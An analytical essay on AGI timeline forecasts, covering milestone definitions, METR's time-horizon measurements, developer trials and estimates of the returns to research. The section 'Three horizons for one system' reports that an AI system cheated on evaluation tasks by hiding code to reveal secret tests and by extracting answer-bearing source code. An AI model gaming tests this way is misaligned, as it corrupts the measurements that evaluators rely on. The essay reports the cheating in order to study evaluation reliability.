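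The division into two kinds of capability is also much cleaner than in reality, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. An acceleration in easily checked work would probably include much of mathematics and most programming, which would have large economic effects of its own. Progress there might spill over into other work. Broad capability can also affect the loop, since a company whose AI is useful to customers has more money for chips and data.

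A feedback model therefore provides stronger support for claims about AI that does AI research than for claims about AI that does nearly everything. The broader claims also require an argument that the extra ability will carry over to other tasks, and few of the parameters in these models are relevant to that.

### What counts as reaching AGI

On the output side, much of the difficulty comes from forecasters using one name for several events. Ord lists this among 14 common mistakes in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. Some people define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Others require it to match a well-educated adult across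 ten areas of cognition, a standard on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Others only want to know when AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Modellers often choose a more specific milestone. The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was for a "superhuman coder". *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines this as an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. It needn't be good at deciding which experiments to run. The AI Futures Model replaced this milestone with the automated coder, which only has to match a company's human coders. An AI qualifies if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with it and still progress as fast as it would if those coders worked without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computation to run the AI.

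Both milestones differ greatly from those in the best-known survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023. In that survey, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better than human workers, and full automation of labour means that they can do every occupation better.

| Milestone | What AI has to be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
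| Superhuman coder | Do an AI company's coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer | 2028, 2030 or 2033 (three forecasts from 2025) |
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff | 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo, December 2025) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better than people | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better than people | 2116 (2023 survey) |

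Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about dates. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports median dates for the superhuman coder of 2028 from Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland and 2033 from the forecasting company FutureSearch, all of whom had worked on the same forecast and agreed on the definition. Without a shared definition, dates are hard even to compare. Jurkovic's date for the superhuman coder is two years earlier than the date that Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave for the easier milestone. Someone who saw only "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2030" couldn't tell that the two forecasters disagree by more than two years.

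The 69 years between the survey's two medians are harder to explain. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, it seems they could do every occupation better too. Sarma and colleagues suggest in their summary that full automation comes later because it also requires companies to deploy the technology, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. In a later chapter, they treat the gap as an effect of how the question was framed, which seems more likely. If so, the researchers' answers depended too heavily on the wording for either 2047 or 2116 to serve as a precise check on a model's output.

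The RAND report, most of which language models drafted under human direction, also uses two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. Its summary defines it as outperforming humans at every task, while its chapter on definitions defines it as carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system could meet the lower standard years before the higher one, so a reader who took 2047 as the date for the lower standard would be using a forecast for a different question.

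Prediction platforms, by contrast, need a question that somebody can settle on a known date, so they replace AGI with a list of specific tests. The median forecast on one such platform, Metaculus, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues think such dates are probably too early for AGI, because a short list of tests is easier to satisfy than the broader idea.

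They also separate the date when a capable system first exists from the dates when businesses use it widely and when it visibly changes the economy or society. Most timeline models, including those based on time horizons, are meant to estimate the first of these dates. When US factories switched to electric power, productivity gains arrived two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

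### How long a horizon is long enough

Unlike a score out of 100%, a time horizon has no natural end point, and forecasters have chosen thresholds far from the 167 hours in the running example. In *Timelines Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated how long a horizon an AI would need on METR's tasks to be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years. For the automated coder, Kokotajlo first required three years, then reduced this to one year in 2026.

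The next table applies the horizon formula to show how much these choices matter. It starts from 11 hours 59 minutes, as before, and uses the 131-day doubling time.

| Required horizon | Working hours | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (running example) | 167 | 3.8 | June 2027 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 250 | 4.4 | August 2027 |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, revised) | 2,000 | 7.4 | September 2028 |
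| 3 years (Kokotajlo, original) | 6,000 | 9.0 | April 2029 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 20,000 | 10.7 | December 2029 |

These are not the forecasters' own dates. Their models allow the trend to bend and require an 80% success rate, while the 11 hours 59 minutes is for 50%. Horizons at 80% are shorter, so using them would add the same number of doublings to every row. The distance between rows is the same for any starting point.

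Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, or 6.3 more doublings, which would take two years and three months at this rate. If horizons double every 196 days, the difference grows to nearly three and a half years. Choosing between METR's three doubling times moved the date for a one-month horizon by only thirteen months. METR can improve its estimate of the doubling time by testing more systems, but more testing on the same tasks won't show which horizon amounts to a superhuman coder.

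A forecaster can require a 10-year horizon on coding tasks without believing that anyone needs to program alone for a decade. METR's tasks are tidier than the work in a real company. If an AI system does worse on untidy work, its horizon on METR's tasks has to be well above the length of the real jobs before it can replace the staff, and the 10 years may include a large allowance for this. A forecaster who expects the skills to transfer well can require only a few weeks. The two requirements then reflect different opinions about how closely performance on METR's tasks corresponds to performance on real work.

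Kokotajlo's cut in the horizon threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. In the formula above, that brings the date forward by about seven months with no change in the measured trend. He may have had good reasons for the cut. In December 2025 he had described the threshold as unsettled and wondered whether a one-month horizon was enough or a 100-year one was needed. He had also explained that the threshold depends on the shape of the trend, because both rest on how one interprets very long horizons. A forecaster who switches from an accelerating curve to a plain exponential, for instance, may have to reconsider the threshold too. Monte Carlo sampling will therefore produce combinations that nobody believes if it draws the threshold and the shape of the curve independently.

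Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up the people who write code. When that speedup reaches a factor of ten or a hundred, he thinks it reasonable to expect that AI's judgement about experiments is also improving a great deal. He is more comfortable with that guess than with matching a horizon to a level of skill. A series of good measurements over several years would make this extrapolation possible, but he knows of none.

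### From research skill to general ability

A company with an automated coder could still depend on its human researchers to decide what to try next. That dependence ends with the second stage of the AI Futures Model, when AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher". This is a very high level of narrow capability in Cunningham's sense. The general milestone comes later, when an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, the project's members ask whether the AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people can do remotely.

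The equations track coding and research, and the model derives the general milestones from them. The AI Futures Project's members describe this step as very rough. They have also mostly stopped using the term AGI in their own work, preferring to give a separate date for each milestone. Separate dates are sensible because the evidence for an automated coder comes from measurements of coding, and there is less of it for more general milestones. Someone who finds the model's forecast for an automated coder convincing has less reason to accept its date for AI that matches experts in law or teaching.

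People usually expect the general milestone soon afterwards because a superhuman AI researcher could work on whatever AI still lacked for general ability. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks AI may still have to get much better at learning on the job and from small amounts of data, and expects such breakthroughs soon after AI research speeds up dramatically. He may well be right if AI lacks only a better method. But if it lacks experience of other kinds of work, somebody has to collect that experience, which could take much longer than running more experiments on a company's own computers. The AI Futures Model has no separate term for this delay, since it assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms.

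## What a time horizon says about real work

Time horizons are probably the most widely used data in current timeline models. The hand-calculated date of June 2027 starts from a time horizon, and the first stage of the AI Futures Model extrapolates their trend. A forecaster who treats a time horizon as the length of real job an AI system can do assumes that METR measured the horizon accurately on its own tasks and that success on those tasks is a fair guide to success at work.

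### From timed humans to a curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, and METR relied on an expert's estimate for the 29% that had no usable human times.

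Each AI system then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours. The curve has two parameters, which METR estimates separately for each system. One is h, the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The other is the slope β (beta), which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon at any success rate p:

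horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's published results imply a slope of about 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If the work needs to be right four times out of five, Opus 4.6 is therefore suited to tasks of about an hour. Its 80% horizon is ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times for earlier systems.

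An AI system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed every time at some of them and fail every time at others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In their reanalysis of 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running a failed task again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

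The formula also produces numbers that have no data behind them. It gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of 20 seconds, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the method's main authors, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

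Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, results on easy tasks also affect the estimate for hard ones. In one check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit a few unexpected failures on short tasks. More tasks of 20 or 50 hours would constrain the curve at the long end, but the January suite had hardly any.

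### Whose hours they are

The human task times used to calculate time horizons contain large errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks that appear longest, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to end up in that group. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR can't rule out that the true effect is zero.

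Another error works in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which of the two is larger. METR counts only successful attempts, and on many of the longer tasks fewer than half of the testers succeed. Leaving out people who gave up makes these tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizons of the systems that complete them. When Kwa and colleagues measured the testers the way they measure AI systems, the testers had a horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is misleadingly low, because the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early and move on to something easier.

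The choice of people to time probably matters more than either. METR's testers come to each task with no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own software projects and timed both outside contractors and the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The AI systems of the time failed at it in all 30 attempts. Overall, the systems' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

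If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to about two and a half hours of an experienced employee's time. Reaching 167 hours of the employee's time instead of the contractor's would take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings, or 10 to 18 months at one doubling every 131 days. These figures are only rough, because the ratio comes from very few issues in a single project.

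### What Kwa says a horizon doesn't mean

In January 2026 Kwa published a list of limitations because he thought many people were overstating what METR's results show. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but it is most commonly misread to mean that the system can work alone for that long. AI systems usually take much less time than people on the tasks they can do.

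Kwa also warns against applying a horizon measured on one kind of work to another. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems' vision is poor. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the method can fail. For reasons Kwa says he still doesn't know, the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance jobs, didn't predict whether an AI system would succeed, even though price should roughly track the hours a job takes.

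Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, most real work depends on things a newcomer doesn't know, and often nobody has defined exactly what a good result would be. Automatic grading is also a problem, because AI companies train their systems on tasks that a program can grade. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

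Very long horizons have no settled meaning. Kokotajlo's original requirement for an automated coder was a horizon of three years. That could mean an AI system can replace someone on a three-year project if it gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. None of METR's tasks involves interacting with a person, so Kwa says there is no right answer as to which it means.

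A horizon also doesn't show how much faster research will go. Estimating that requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and coding by hand when they do a task of a given length with a given system. Kwa suggests getting this from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. People may have to step in half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some work is also worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Any model that uses horizons to predict how much AI speeds up research therefore needs another source for the conversion from horizon to speedup.

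### Three horizons for one system

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, in June and detected more cheating than in any public system it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

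The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts. The table's last column applies the formula for a 167-hour horizon, starting from METR's 26 June 2026 report and using a doubling time of 131 days.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
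| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underrate the system, which might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the system with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

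METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading systems. It based this partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one system, but a forecaster can't use that judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued.

### Whether passing code is usable

Several studies have compared success on automatic tests with what people would accept at work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, AI systems from early 2025 often wrote working code that wasn't usable as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

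METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI systems, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and said whether they would merge each one into the official code. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written it. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI systems.

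Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so that a system with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

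METR's study shows that a pass rate overstates how much finished work a company would get from the same systems without revision or better prompting. METR doesn't conclude that the systems were incapable of better work. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults.

A gap in pass rates can produce a much larger gap in horizons. Suppose maintainers accept 70% of Opus 4.6's passing solutions at every task length. The model then has to pass the automatic test 71% of the time for half of its attempts to be accepted, and the formula gives a horizon of about 2 hours 36 minutes instead of 12 hours. If maintainers accepted only half of the passing solutions, the model would have to pass every time, which the formula doesn't predict at any task length. The 70% is hypothetical, since nobody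 has run this kind of review on METR's tasks.

### Whether developers get faster

METR has also measured how AI affects people doing their normal work. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system at the time, had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks took about that long. METR (2025) suggested that automatic scoring partly explained the contrast, because much of the developers' work had requirements that no program could check.

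METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, it cut task time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

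METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers wouldn't join a study that made them do half their work without AI, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

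*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the experiment and tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large benefit, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, which its author didn't offer as a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that newer systems do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

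The trials show that a time horizon is a poor guide to how much an AI system helps somebody working alongside it. The first trial found a slowdown when horizons were an hour long. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published their paper, but the second trial, which overlapped with that period, still couldn't establish a speed-up with confidence. The trials don't test the horizon directly, because it concerns an AI system doing a whole task without a person.

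### When a rough measurement still gives a good trend

Kwa accepts all these limitations but still stands by the main result, the rate of growth. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and Opus 4.6 has one more than 20,000 times as long. He argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds, because an error of that size is small compared with the growth since then.

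This defence works when the error is a constant factor, which moves the whole trend line up or down but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Such an error delays the date at which real work reaches a threshold by only a fixed amount. Kwa and colleagues worked out an example starting from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Halving every horizon delays the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

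Some evidence suggests that the error is roughly constant. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues more generally that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests METR is measuring something real.

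Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis supports this. It gives each system an ability score based on which tasks the system solves, and the score doesn't have to correspond to any number of hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the reanalysis's own recalculated horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

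The defence fails when the error changes with task length. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths are annotators' estimates. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated the length of the easiest tasks the most, which probably made the horizons of weaker systems too short and the measured growth too steep.

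METR's own long tasks could cause the same problem, since most of them have no measured human times. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the times assigned to these tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The effect depends on how much of the trend one uses. The next table shows the effect if the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 is twice its true value and the horizon at the start of each period is correct.

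| Start of the trend | Measured doublings | True doublings | Increase in doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 7% |
| Start of 2024 | About 8 | About 7 | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 39% |

So the argument from several orders of magnitude is a much stronger defense of the trend since 2019 than of the faster recent trend. Forecasters who expect AGI soonest tend to rely on the recent trend.

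An error that changes over time is harder to detect. Scores on METR's tasks could rise faster than usefulness at work if AI companies train mostly on work that a program can grade, or if models cheat more often without METR noticing. Suppose the ratio of the measured horizon to the real one doubles every year. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to 204 days for real work, and the date for reaching 167 hours would move from June 2027 to March 2028, even if the two horizons started out equal.

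So far there is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and real work is widening. In the SWE-bench study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones (standard error 5.5). When METR included only systems that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no drift or with a large one in either direction. The gap could also narrow, since the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the quality of the code. Settling the question would take repeated measurements of real work rather than more test scores of the same kind, but METR's developer trial became unreliable, partly because developers had grown unwilling to work without AI.

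## Why the best-fitting parameter may not be the true quantity

METR could improve its measurements with more tasks and better timings. Other parameters in timeline models are harder to measure because nobody can observe them directly. The most important are the returns to research, which determine whether progress speeds up or slows down when AI improves AI. Researchers estimate these returns by finding the value at which an equation best fits past data. If the equation is wrong, that value can be wrong too, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

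### A straight line through a curved process

Engineers and climate scientists face the same problem when they fit a simulation to observations. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters. A physical parameter stands for something real, such as the strength of gravity, and has a true value even if the simulation is poor. A tuning parameter has no meaning outside the simulation, so its right value is whichever one fits best. The returns to research are a physical parameter, which forecasters estimate from years when people did the research and then apply to a time when AI does it.

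Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to fit simulations that allows for their faults. In words, their equation is

observation = model at its best parameter values + model discrepancy + noise

The best value of a physical parameter is its true value, which isn't necessarily the value that fits the data best. Model discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model's output at the best parameter values. Unlike noise, which varies from one observation to the next, it doesn't average out, because the model is wrong in the same way each time.

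Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show what happens if a researcher ignores the discrepancy. Their example is a simple machine that turns effort, x, into work, y. The model is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. Its true value is 0.65. In the real machine, friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the work done is

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The machine does 0.62 units of work instead of 0.65 at an effort of 1, and 2.17 instead of 2.60 at an effort of 4. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (slides, O'Hagan 2015) gives the estimates of β from fitting the straight line to noisy observations, with the standard deviation of each estimate in brackets.

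| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, increasing the number of observations from 11 to 91 cuts the standard deviation by more than half but hardly changes the estimate. The estimate is three standard deviations from the true value with 11 observations and more than six with 91. One estimate in the table, 0.656, is nearly right, but only because the noise in its 31 observations happened to offset the friction.

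The bottom row is easy to check. The best-fitting slope for a line through the origin is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x². With unlimited, evenly spread observations, the sums become integrals, and the slope is 0.65 × ∫x²/(1 + 0.05x)dx ÷ ∫x²dx. This gives 0.605, 0.566 and 0.529, which match O'Hagan's figures except that the middle one differs by 0.001.

A machine has only one frictionless efficiency, so an estimate that depends on the range of effort is a sign that the model is wrong. METR's doubling times similarly depend on the starting year, but in that case the rate of progress may really have changed.

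The wrong slope is still useful for some predictions. At an effort of 3, the machine does 1.70 units of work. The fitted slope of 0.571 predicts 1.71, while the true slope of 0.65 predicts 1.95. At an effort of 20, far beyond the data, the machine does 6.5 units, but the fitted slope predicts 11.4 and the true slope predicts 13. So a researcher who wants to extrapolate needs to know both the true parameter and how the discrepancy grows.

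### What the data can't supply

If a researcher tries to fix this by adding an unknown discrepancy to the model and estimating it together with the parameter, the observations alone can't separate the two. Even unlimited data would reveal only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy. For example, at an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work. A slope of 0.65 predicts 1.30 and fits perfectly with a discrepancy of −0.12, while a slope of 0.5 predicts 1.00 and fits perfectly with a discrepancy of +0.18. The researcher can find a suitable discrepancy for either slope at every other level of effort too.

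Kennedy and O'Hagan represent the discrepancy as a flexible curve that they expect, before seeing any data, to average zero. For the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that this approach gives a much wider range of plausible efficiencies. The range no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions become accurate within the range of the data but remain unreliable beyond it.

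Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they added realistic information about the discrepancy. They required it to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to fall as effort rose. The requirement that it start out flat matters most. Near zero effort, the machine's output rises by 0.65 for each unit of effort, so with a slope of 0.5 the discrepancy would have to start by rising at 0.15 per unit, which this requirement rules out. The researchers based the requirement on what they knew about friction rather than on the data.

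The information about the discrepancy also has to be right. Li and Xiong estimated gravity from the fall of a ball, using a model that ignores air resistance. The true value in their example is 10, but the best fit is 7.41. Assuming that the discrepancy averaged zero over the whole one-second fall gave 7.76. Assuming this only for the first half-second, when the ball is slower and air matters less, gave 8.94. They got exactly 10 only by supplying the correct average discrepancy, which nobody would know in practice. *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) estimates the parameters correctly by assuming that the discrepancy is confined to some limited region. That assumption would fail for the simple machine, where friction affects every level of effort above zero.

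When there are few observations, the information has to come from experts. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide to this process, recommends asking them to list the model's known defects and then estimate how much correcting each one would change the output. For a timeline model, modellers would have to quantify defects that they usually only mention.

### Estimating the returns to research

Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above 1. To estimate r, researchers usually assume that efficiency has grown at a steady rate. In that case, the extra research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and

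r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, applied this to OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, the company's computation grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill gave computation a weight of two thirds in research effort because it made up about that share of research spending. The logarithm of efficiency grew by 1.1 a year and that of effort by 1.15, so r is about 0.96. When they measured effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The uncertainty was large enough that r could be above or below 1.

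Ho and Whitfill consider the data flawed because neither measure of effort covers all the research that contributed. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that helped make current language models possible, but adding every vision paper would include much irrelevant work. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic research that the company learned from. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's staff and chips, total effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and r is higher than 0.96. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they couldn't check whether progress had been steady.

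They object that the equation describes economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to a period in which research labour might grow a thousandfold. The equation sets no firm limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run.

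Even with a correct equation, one steady trend can't determine both of its exponents, λ (the effect of more researchers) and β (the growing difficulty of ideas). A λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5 have the same ratio, r = 1.6, as a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.25, so both pairs fit the same history. But after AI takes over the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 81% as long as the previous one with the first pair and 90% as long with the second. O'Hagan notes that this problem, known as equifinality, is common in simulations with many parameters.

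Ho and Whitfill can quantify one source of error. Past research effort included rapidly growing computation, whereas in a software-only explosion, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates, the number of chips stays fixed. If computation has a weight of two thirds, extra AI researchers count for only the remaining third. The 0.96 then falls to 0.32, and the estimates based on papers also fall below 1. This correction is much larger than, for example, the error from misjudging OpenAI's spending on computation by a few percentage points.

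Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of such data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computation budgets and comparing how much progress each makes. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of the past gain came from better data rather than better algorithms. The obstacle is cost, since few organisations can afford the training runs needed to test ideas at the largest scale.

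### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

The correction from 0.96 to 0.32 assumes a particular relationship between researchers and computation. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits progress. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, just as each car needs one driver.

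The next table shows why σ matters so much. It assumes that labour and computation have equal weight and that only labour increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses the third row and puts the limit at about 30 times the present pace. That would still be a dramatic change, though not an explosion in the mathematical sense.

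*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs should use σ% more computation per researcher. The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

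When Whitfill and Wu measured computation by the number of calculations, they estimated σ at 2.58. Computation had become much cheaper, yet companies were spending a larger share of their money on it, which is how buyers treat substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on systems close to the size of the best ones. If a company has ten times the computation but its largest system also takes ten times as much to train, it can't run any more of these tests than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and companies were still spending a larger share on them, so the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

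If σ is above 1, AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, they could do so only if progress would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even after allowing for guesswork in the data, their standard errors for the two estimates, 0.66 and 0.42, are far too small to explain the difference between them. As with the simple machine, the choice of model matters more than the statistical uncertainty in either model.

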